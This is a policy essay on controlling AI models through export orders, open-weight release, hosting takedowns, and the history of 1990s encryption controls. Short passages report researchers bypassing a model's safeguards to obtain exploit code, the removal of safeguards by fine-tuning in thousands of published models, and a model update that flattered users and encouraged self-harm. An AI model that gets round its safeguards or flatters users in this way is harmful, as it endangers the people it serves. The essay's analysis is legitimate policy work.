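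Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which tells a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

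The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld from foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this.

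On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. It applied to all users as soon as access returned.

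A host can therefore shut a closed model off everywhere within hours, or restrict it to named organisations once it has checked them. It cannot instantly sort millions of existing users by nationality if it has never collected proof of it. A government could require such checks in advance, though this would reduce privacy and convenience, and a developer could then enforce the rule with each new request. Foreign companies may still copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers. A host can watch for this, and it requires sustained access and further training, which a company with a copy of the weights does not need.

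The law does not match these practical differences well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order, because users of a hosted model receive only its answers, and the regulations have generally treated "release" as handing over the technology itself. Handing over weights would probably count as a release. Tech Policy Press observes that the weights of the leading closed American models never leave US territory, while open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. Whether American law would let the government block publication in advance is a separate question.

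GLM-5.2 appeared in the same week. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, describe it as the market's response to the order and date its open release to the day after. But according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, Z.ai gave the model to paying subscribers on 13 June and did not publish the weights until 16 June. NVIDIA (2026) also dates the weights to 16 June. Z.ai cannot have trained a model with 753 billion weights overnight, so only the timing and marketing of the release could have been a response to the order.

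On 17 June, one day after publication, Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different hosts. Most charged $1.40 per million input tokens (fragments of text), compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one leaderboard for building web pages, GLM-5.2 ranked second, behind only Fable 5, which nobody could use at the time. An order to one of the nine companies to stop offering the model would not have stopped the other eight, or anyone who had saved the 1.51-terabyte download. By 2 July the American company Nvidia was offering the model on its own site and listed the deployment area as "Global".

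GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable and did not fully replace it, so users outside the United States lost some capability for nearly three weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lasting effect was that foreign customers lost trust in American suppliers and so turned towards open-weight models. They are arguing against export controls on deployed models, and a few weeks of announcements cannot prove a lasting change.

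### Whether refusals travel with the copy

If weights cannot be kept inside a border, a developer might try to make them safe enough to release worldwide, but people who hold copies can undo that safety work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that publication changes the question from whether the released model is safe to whether anyone can still control what others make from it.

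Users can leave out any separate filters, so the only safeguards that come with every copy are the refusals trained into the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review research on how long these refusals last and conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They argue that tamper-resistant training can at most make harmful changes expensive and tedious.

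One person can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which then spreads in the same way as the original. This makes the safeguards less useful than they would be if everyone who wanted an unsafe version had to remove them personally. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Some of the thousands may work poorly, and many people who download them probably only want a model that refuses fewer harmless requests. But a resident of a strict country who finds one that works well can use it without knowing how to fine-tune a model.

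OpenAI had expected people to modify gpt-oss, so before release it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, to see how dangerous an altered version might be. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Fine-tuning is a better test than counting the original model's refusals, because it measures what the model can do once those refusals are gone. Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the result by its own standards and without outside oversight, and that the standard becomes looser as other developers release stronger models. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

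Casper and colleagues also compare gpt-oss with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

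Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to give the most durable protection. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

Filtering does not always work, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that it holds up better when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering than when they target a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as toxic language. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, since they can learn more from whatever slips through and may piece together a dangerous idea from harmless texts. Hacking data is particularly awkward to filter because defenders of computer systems need much of the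 same knowledge as attackers. Moonshot's cut to the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered the model's test score only modestly.

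## Hosting platforms as a point of control

Most people who download a model's weights get them from one of a few websites, so a government with power over those sites might keep a dangerous model from users far outside its borders. Özcan and colleagues describe Hugging Face as a central repository where developers typically publish open models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026, and by September the site had more than three million.

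In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" but wants the US government's safety review to cover open models as well as closed ones, and a ban on any model that fails. Critics say that bad actors would download a banned model abroad. He replies that they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these. He says a banned model would go underground and become as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else on the dark web. He adds that governments ban guns and child pornography even though some people break the law.

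MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is offshore facilities, and companies and customers outside US jurisdiction, and he does not claim that an American order would be enough worldwide. He proposes cooperation with China, with access to the American market as leverage. Whether one country's order to a host can affect users everywhere depends on how many people could find the weights elsewhere and would bother to.

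### How a takedown works

Hugging Face grew by at least 330,000 models between the end of February and early September 2026, or about 1,800 a day. Nobody could examine them all closely before publication, so a takedown usually starts with a user's report, a letter from a rights holder's lawyer or an order from a public authority. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of models that produce fake images of real people, concluded that Hugging Face seemed to enforce its rules mostly in reaction to complaints.

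Staff then compare the model with the site's rules or the law and choose a response. They can label the page as unsuitable for some audiences, or gate it so that users must log in and either accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading. They can also disable downloads, delete the repository or close the uploader's account. A site can also make a model harder to find without removing it. Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, did this in April 2025 with content showing real people and stopped creators from earning money on it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

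When a host deletes a repository, its links break and programs that fetch the model by name stop working. Copies on other sites, on people's own machines and on BitTorrent remain. The host can look for exact copies on its own servers by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight or compressing the model produces a completely different hash, so the host has to find modified versions through their names and descriptions or by comparing the weights themselves.

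### Removal before and after people have copied a model

Hosting platforms are most effective when they block a model before anyone can download it, because people may already have saved copies by the time a platform removes it. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that Civitai blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for generating child sexual abuse material, and removed about five to ten models a month.

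A government can also act early if it knows a release is coming. In August 2026, for example, MacCarthy noted that Meta planned to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model. Such notice gives officials time to prepare an order to Hugging Face, but a developer can use the same time to upload the files elsewhere.

Hugging Face acted late in the case of GPT-4chan, which Gorwa and Veale (2023) examine in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher published the language model, which has about six billion weights. He had fine-tuned it on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse, and had used it to run bots there. Hugging Face at first switched off the tool for trying the model on its site but allowed downloads, on condition that the page carried clear warnings. As criticism from researchers grew, it disabled downloads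 too. The model takes up only about 12 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and people continued to share it through BitTorrent. The documentation for a popular program for running models at home listed links to copies. It is unclear how many people obtained the model this way, or how many gave up.

Civitai's removals in 2025 were much larger. In May it banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses, many of which were used to make sexual images without consent. It cited pressure from payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models.

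Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deleting the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. Some shared software that moved the models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July, more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model". Searching the site for a celebrity's name would not have found them, so the archivists built a separate site where users could enter a deleted model's old name, link or hash and get a link to the new copy.

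Hugging Face's rules may not have prohibited these models. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, the rules ban models that depict identifiable people without their consent. 404 Media found a ban on sexual content made without consent but no explicit ban on models of real people. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* accused the company of failing to live up to its stated ethics.

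### What studies of takedowns measure

The 5,000 models on Hugging Face are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted. Other copies probably survived elsewhere, since 404 Media searched only Hugging Face. People also had many private copies. Hawkins and colleagues had counted nearly 35,000 deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022.

Other studies report higher survival rates, partly because of how they chose their samples. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models that 4chan users had shared for making sexual images. Almost all the links led to one archive site. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, yet people could still download them. But the study collected only working links, so it could not include models that had vanished everywhere.

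In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting different versions and copies separately. An archive site listed 8,318 of these, and Civitai had already removed the originals of 997 (12%) of those. Because this sample leaves out models that disappeared entirely, a better test of a takedown is to start with a list of removed models and look for surviving copies, as 404 Media did with the Zurich researchers' data.

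Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. This looks more like copying than migration, because the number of new models of this kind on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had an empty description or none, so moderators were less likely to notice them. These models survived Civitai's ban because another American company continued to host them. An order that also covered Hugging Face and required it to search for matching files could have removed many of them. The archive is therefore evidence that one site can do little alone, but it is weaker evidence about what a national order binding every American host could do.

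A few accounts also make most of the compressed copies of language models with their safeguards removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce availability, because each has 2.4 copies on average. That average is misleading, since about 1,800 of the copies were made from one producer's 192 originals, and the other originals average fewer than two copies each. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that the account's models persist elsewhere but does not measure how many. It also classified the repositories with an AI model and did not check the results by hand.

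The strongest language models may be harder to re-host than anything in these studies. Most of the models Wang and colleagues found were small add-ons to an existing image model, whereas the Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes. At an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, sending it to a thousand people would cost a host $78,000. Hugging Face does not charge users for such downloads. If it removed the model, people would need another host willing to pay, or enough volunteers sharing the file through BitTorrent, and either seems likely for a model that many people want.

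### Which governments can compel a host

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives private parties a quick way to get a file removed. A host that promptly removes a file after a valid notice is protected from damages, and the uploader can contest the removal. It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program rather than a human author produces the numbers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most civil claims over material that users upload, but not from federal criminal law. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives sites 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, but it does not apply to the models that make such images.

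None of these laws lets an agency order a host to delete a model because the model is dangerous. The government would probably have to use export controls or sanctions, and it is unclear whether the courts would allow that. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights Open Questions* mentions that the Treasury threatened sanctions in July 2026, around the time the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy American models.

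Sanctions can make a host act quickly. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. A professor at Johns Hopkins University soon republished the code on GitHub, and in September the Treasury said the sanctions did not forbid Americans to copy the code and share it online.

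The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosts that serve users in the EU, wherever the company is based. A host that knows about illegal content and does not act can lose its protection from liability, and national authorities can order it to remove such content. But no EU law makes it generally illegal to host a powerful model's weights. An order can cover only as much territory as its purpose requires, so a host might only have to block the page for visitors from Europe.

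Another route is the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The provider is normally the developer, not the hosting site, and cannot recall copies that people have saved. Gorwa and Veale, who wrote while the act was still a proposal, also consider the powers of market-surveillance authorities, which act against unsafe products.

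China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including Alibaba's ModelScope, to delete prohibited information and stop it from spreading, and authorities can order them to do so. Wang and colleagues found 20 of their 23,947 models on ModelScope, compared with 621 on Hugging Face. China's strict rules on sexual content may explain part of the difference, though a keyword search could also have missed models with less explicit descriptions.

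### ModelScope as the alternative host

If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model, the developer could continue to offer it on ModelScope, a Chinese platform. Users with some technical knowledge can switch easily. For example, vLLM downloads models from ModelScope instead of Hugging Face if the user changes one setting. Chinese developers already have reason to use a Chinese site because the national firewall blocks Hugging Face.

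The US government could put pressure on Alibaba, which has customers and investors abroad. But it could not expect ModelScope to comply with an order as routinely as an American company would. If the Chinese government wanted ModelScope to keep hosting the model, the takedown would become a dispute between the two countries.

The Chinese government has the reverse problem. It can have a model removed from ModelScope and tell the developer to delete its page on Hugging Face, but it has no direct authority over copies that other people have uploaded there. If both governments ordered the removal of the same model, both sites would have to comply, and people without a copy would have to look for smaller hosts or BitTorrent links. The objection is much stronger when the two governments act together than when one acts alone.

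### What Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would change

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports a price of $11.9 billion, plus about $1 billion in shares to retain staff. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

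Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would do little to extend the US government's legal reach, because Hugging Face is already an American company. But Nvidia would then decide whether to comply with an order, negotiate or go to court. Nvidia needs licences to export some of its most advanced chips, which would give officials leverage they lack over an independent Hugging Face.

Nvidia also has more money for lawyers and good reason to resist, since people who run open models often buy or rent its chips. Nvidia says it is the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion of open models from the government's safety review partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. In its filing on the purchase, Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions on Chinese models could materially harm Hugging Face's business, according to Fox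 Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will support models "from every model builder" and that users will not need Nvidia's chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports the promise but suggests that rival chip makers may still become less willing to rely on the site. If they and their customers moved to other hosts, especially outside the United States, an order to Hugging Face would affect fewer people. The promise also would not protect a model from a valid legal order.

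### Whom a takedown would stop

For casual users, the objection is largely right. They rely on search results and simple installation, and many would give up if a model disappeared from the main sites. 10a Labs examined 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend language models with their safeguards removed. It found that 43% mentioned Ollama, a program that downloads and installs a model with a single command, and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new projects began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before production of these modified models surged. This suggests that ease of installation matters more than the number of models, though the timing alone does not prove it.

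Reducing casual use is valuable when the harm grows with the number of users, as it does with fake sexual images. A takedown that stops nine out of ten people from making them would prevent a great deal of abuse, even if the tenth finds another copy of the model. Takedowns offer much less protection against a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, which a single capable group could cause.

Most firms would obey a ban in their own country because they usually have lawyers and something to lose, but an order to Hugging Face would not be enough to enforce it. Futurum's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* reports that only 27 to 29% of surveyed enterprises building their own AI applications obtain models through a hub or marketplace, while the share that go directly to a developer has risen from 37% to 47% in a year. Firms that already have the weights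 would keep them unless the law forbade their use. A company in Brazil or Indonesia would have no general duty to follow an American ban and could download the model from ModelScope.

Organised criminals need only one copy of a model and one person who can set it up. That person can offer it to others through an ordinary chat service. Of the 1,643 projects that 10a Labs found, 110 mention a connection to the messaging app Telegram. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 as explicitly malicious. Many of their creators probably chose the most convenient source, so takedowns could slow the less skilled ones, but the better organised would look elsewhere. MacCarthy's comparison with the dark web weakens his argument, because criminals already buy stolen card details and malicious software there. Cloud companies that run models for customers may be a better place to stop criminals who lack the hardware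 for a very large model.

A takedown would have almost no effect on states' access to a model. An intelligence service can download every notable model on the day of release and store it indefinitely, at a trivial cost for a government. Any state that wanted Kimi K3 could have saved it in July 2026, and a later order to Hugging Face or ModelScope would not affect that copy.

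## How export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like model weights, the software was a file that anyone could copy, and programmers in many other countries could write their own. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

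### Why the United States classed encryption with weapons

American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, quotes a State Department official who feared that the spread of encryption would help foreign armed forces, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications.

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president list "defense articles" that nobody may export without a licence. The list included tanks, military radar and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (Judge Richey, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Anyone who exported such software without a licence risked up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to *Dubois' correspondence*.

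Before late 1996, the list covered encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, the machine could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

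The rules let anyone export a book containing encryption source code but required a licence to export the same text on a floppy disk. From the end of 1996 the regulations stated this distinction explicitly, though officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The regulations also counted posting encryption software on the internet as an export, unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it.

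### PGP and the investigation of Philip Zimmermann

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he recalls sending it to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists around the world. The other posted it to American bulletin boards and to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups, where he marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request.

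PGP soon spread abroad despite the label. Volunteer engineers improved it, and Zimmermann (2021) says in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that version 2.0 came out in ten foreign languages in September 1992.

The US Customs Service investigated for three years whether Zimmermann had broken the export law. *PGP Customs investigation subpoena* (1993) describes a September 1993 subpoena that required ViaCrypt, a company about to sell a commercial version of PGP, to hand over its records on the program's international distribution since June 1991. In January 1996 prosecutors told Zimmermann's lawyer that they would not charge him, so no court decided whether posting the program on Usenet had been an illegal export. The prosecutors' letter, reproduced in *Dubois' email announcement of the investigations end*, is two sentences long and gives no reason.

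In a court declaration later that year, Zimmermann called PGP the de facto worldwide standard for encrypted email. He had a commercial interest in promoting it, but people abroad were clearly using and adapting the program. In Norway, Schumacher (1996) introduced an international version, *Pretty Good Privacy version 2.6.3i*, based on source code from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He warned that it was probably illegal to use in the United States, for patent reasons, but fine almost everywhere else.

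### Exporting the source code as a book

People who wanted to build on copies of PGP that had left the United States without a licence worried about the legal risk. Printed source code offered a way around this. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, and *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995) described work at the University of Bremen to scan the printed code back into software. The book's foreword warned that the State Department had not cleared the book for export, but international distributors sold it anyway.

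In 1997 Zimmermann's company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., published the source code of PGP 5.0 in print. The company said the purpose was peer review and pointed out that the export regulations did not cover printed code. Schumacher and other activists bought the books, 12 volumes with 6,000 pages of code, and took them to Norway, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. They scanned the pages and converted the images to text with character-recognition software. Antonomasia (1997) reported in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that about 80 volunteers then corrected the errors until the program compiled.

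The code appeared on the University of Oslo's website on 11 August, about two months after the books went on sale. Farber (1997), in *Encryption detour discovered from PC week*, passed on a news report that called this a perfect demonstration of the holes in American policy, because shipping the same code on a disk would have been illegal.

PGP 5.0 was available abroad even without the scanning. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) mentions that the code had already appeared on a Dutch site, which did not claim that the export was legal. The volunteers' scanned copy had a stronger claim to legality, which mattered most to people and companies that could be harmed by a legal dispute. Even that claim was uncertain, because it was unclear whether any court had approved the method.

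The activists used the method again for PGP 6.0.2 in 1999. By then the scanning was routine, but Schumacher lacked some of the tools needed to build the program and asked for help in a message that Max Inux (1999) forwarded in *PGP 6.0.2 source is availabile !*.

Nobody could move a large AI model in printed books. At 3,000 characters a page and two characters per byte, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill about a billion pages. Downloading them is much easier, and the books were useful only because the law treated paper differently from electronic copies.

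### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three Americans challenged the controls in court. One of them, an engineer named Philip Karn, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several encryption methods. He learned within three weeks that he could. He then asked about a diskette with the same code. The department classed it as a defense article and rejected his appeals.

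Judge Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the munitions list. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code, but found that the government was restricting it because of what it could do rather than any idea it expressed. Such a restriction is valid if it serves an important interest and is narrow enough. As for the different treatment of the book, Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

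Karn had also argued that the control was pointless because the code was already available abroad. Richey declined to weigh this argument, holding that foreign policy was for the president to decide. He added that without the restriction, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the government changed the rules, so no appeals court ever fully reviewed Richey's decision. As a trial court's ruling, it does not bind other courts.

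Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish an academic paper, the source code, and instructions in English, and the State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. It withdrew its claim over the paper after he sued in 1995. The source code was less than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until the user added a component called a one-way hash function. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show how easily a hash function could be turned into an encryption method.

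Daniel Bernstein won his challenge to the export licensing rules before Judge Marilyn Patel and then, in May 1999, by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, and that it lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. Fletcher expressed no view on object code, the zeros and ones that a computer runs. According to Internet Library, the second judge in the majority saw merit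 in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive.

This decision is not a precedent, although people still cite it as having established that code is speech. On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel (Chief Judge Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel dismissed his claim because he lacked standing, meaning that he was not in a position to sue over them (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

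Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to put his encryption programs on his website. The ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* says he also worried that the rules might prevent him from accepting foreign students. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that export controls covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence to export an electronic version if it contained controlled software.

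In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial court's ruling that the First Amendment did not protect encryption source code. Chief Judge Martin (2000) wrote in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected even though it also has a practical function. National security could still justify restrictions, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court did not decide whether the export controls met this standard, and sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new rules.

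Of the three cases, only *Junger* left a binding appellate ruling, and it applies only to federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. The court held that source code is protected but did not decide how far the government may restrict its export. Whether the court's reasoning extends to model weights is a separate question.

### What companies in other countries sold

While the lawsuits continued, foreign companies were selling the kind of encryption product that American companies could not export. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that widespread use of cryptography in the US and abroad was "inevitable in the long run". The committee recommended allowing the export of the DES cipher and gradually relaxing the other controls, without abolishing them (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign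 Encryption Products*, 1999).

By May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues, based mainly at George Washington University, had found 805 foreign encryption products in 35 countries, compared with 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain led with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used strong methods such as Triple DES, which applies DES three times, or IDEA, a Swiss method with a 128-bit key. The researchers also listed 512 foreign manufacturers and distributors in at least 67 countries.

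These counts show that a determined buyer had many alternatives, but not how many people used them. Only about a fifth of the products definitely offered strong encryption. Some of the increase since 1997 may reflect more searching, because the researchers found the additional 149 products in three weeks. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey. However, the researchers had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged their quality comparable to that of American ones on average.

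Some foreign companies used the American rules as a selling point. Cybernetica, in Estonia, told customers that its country's laws let it export strong encryption almost anywhere. Brokat, in Germany, sold software that added 128-bit encryption to the 40-bit export versions of American web browsers. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had grown from almost nothing to 250 employees in four years and held half of the European internet banking market. Encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue but had helped it win the rest of its business.

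Some American firms took advantage of looser controls abroad too. Hoffman and colleagues report that they financed or bought foreign encryption companies and left the staff in place so that they could ship products from those countries.

Foreign encryption was less freely available than these examples suggest. In 1996 a joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found that every major producer country controlled encryption exports to some extent. American software still dominated world markets. The study also found that buyers could not easily tell how strong a product was, so a product labeled as using DES could sell even if it was less secure than claimed.

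### The new rules of 1996 and 2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which controls goods with both civilian and military uses. For two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans for key recovery, a system that lets a third party obtain a user's key so that the authorities can read the messages. If a product included key recovery, they could export it with keys of any length after a single review.

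Customers had little reason to want key recovery. The 1998 advisory committee found that the policy had damaged trust in American products because foreign governments and competitors told buyers that all such products contained a back door.

In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop most of the remaining limits, and the new rule took effect in January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Anyone could publish encryption source code online if they sent officials a copy or the web address. The government made these changes mostly by adding exceptions, and Martin noted that the general licence requirement remained.

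### Why the government gave way

Litigation alone did not force the change. The government won *Karn*, Judge Patel's order in *Bernstein* was on hold during the appeal, and no final ruling required a new policy. But officials twice changed the rules while cases were pending, which spared them a final decision that might have gone against them. The lawsuits may best explain the exception for published source code, which the plaintiffs wanted and which was worth relatively little to companies selling finished products.

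Congress also applied pressure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, three House committees approved versions of a bill to relax the controls in 1999, and a Senate committee approved a related bill. Two other House committees reported much more restrictive versions, and neither the House bill nor the Senate bill went further.

Online trade and foreign competition were probably the main reasons the government relaxed the controls in 2000. By the late 1990s banks and shops needed encryption for ordinary payments, so companies could no longer treat it as an optional, specialist product. American firms could point to customers they had lost to foreign rivals such as Brokat. PGP's spread had already shown that determined individuals could get strong encryption, but the government kept the controls for more than eight years after PGP's release. By 2000,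 however, the controls were costing American companies business in a large and growing market. This explanation is an inference from the timing and content of the 2000 rule, which freed commercial products and went well beyond what the plaintiffs had asked for.

### What the controls delayed

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who looked for it, but they slowed its arrival in the products most people used. The export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers had only 40-bit encryption, and few users would have replaced or added to the software that came with their computers. The Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged in 1996 that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by the civil-liberties coalition GILC, still called export controls "the most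 powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption.

Export controls may still have helped intelligence agencies by keeping ordinary users' traffic weakly encrypted for years, even if the most careful targets used PGP. Delaying access to a dangerous AI model might help a government less, because a few determined users could do much of the harm. Encryption was also much easier to reproduce. A student could write Snuffle in a few pages, and small firms in dozens of countries sold working products, whereas few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. A country that withholds weights may therefore face fewer foreign substitutes, provided that nobody else publishes a comparable model.

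American law stopped requiring weak encryption in exported software in 2000, but many web servers continued to support the old export settings so that they could communicate with old browsers. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone able to interfere with a connection could make a modern browser and a server fall back to 512-bit export keys. These keys were for a different kind of encryption from the 40-bit keys, but by then they were also easy to break. Browser makers and server operators had to remove the export settings.

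## Whether US law would let the government restrict published weights

No American court has decided whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers a model's weights. Existing export rules generally don't cover published files, so to restrict an open-weight release the government would have to change those rules or get a new law from Congress, and then defend the restriction in court. The encryption cases are the closest precedents, but weights differ from encryption source code in ways that mostly help the government.

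### How weights differ from encryption source code

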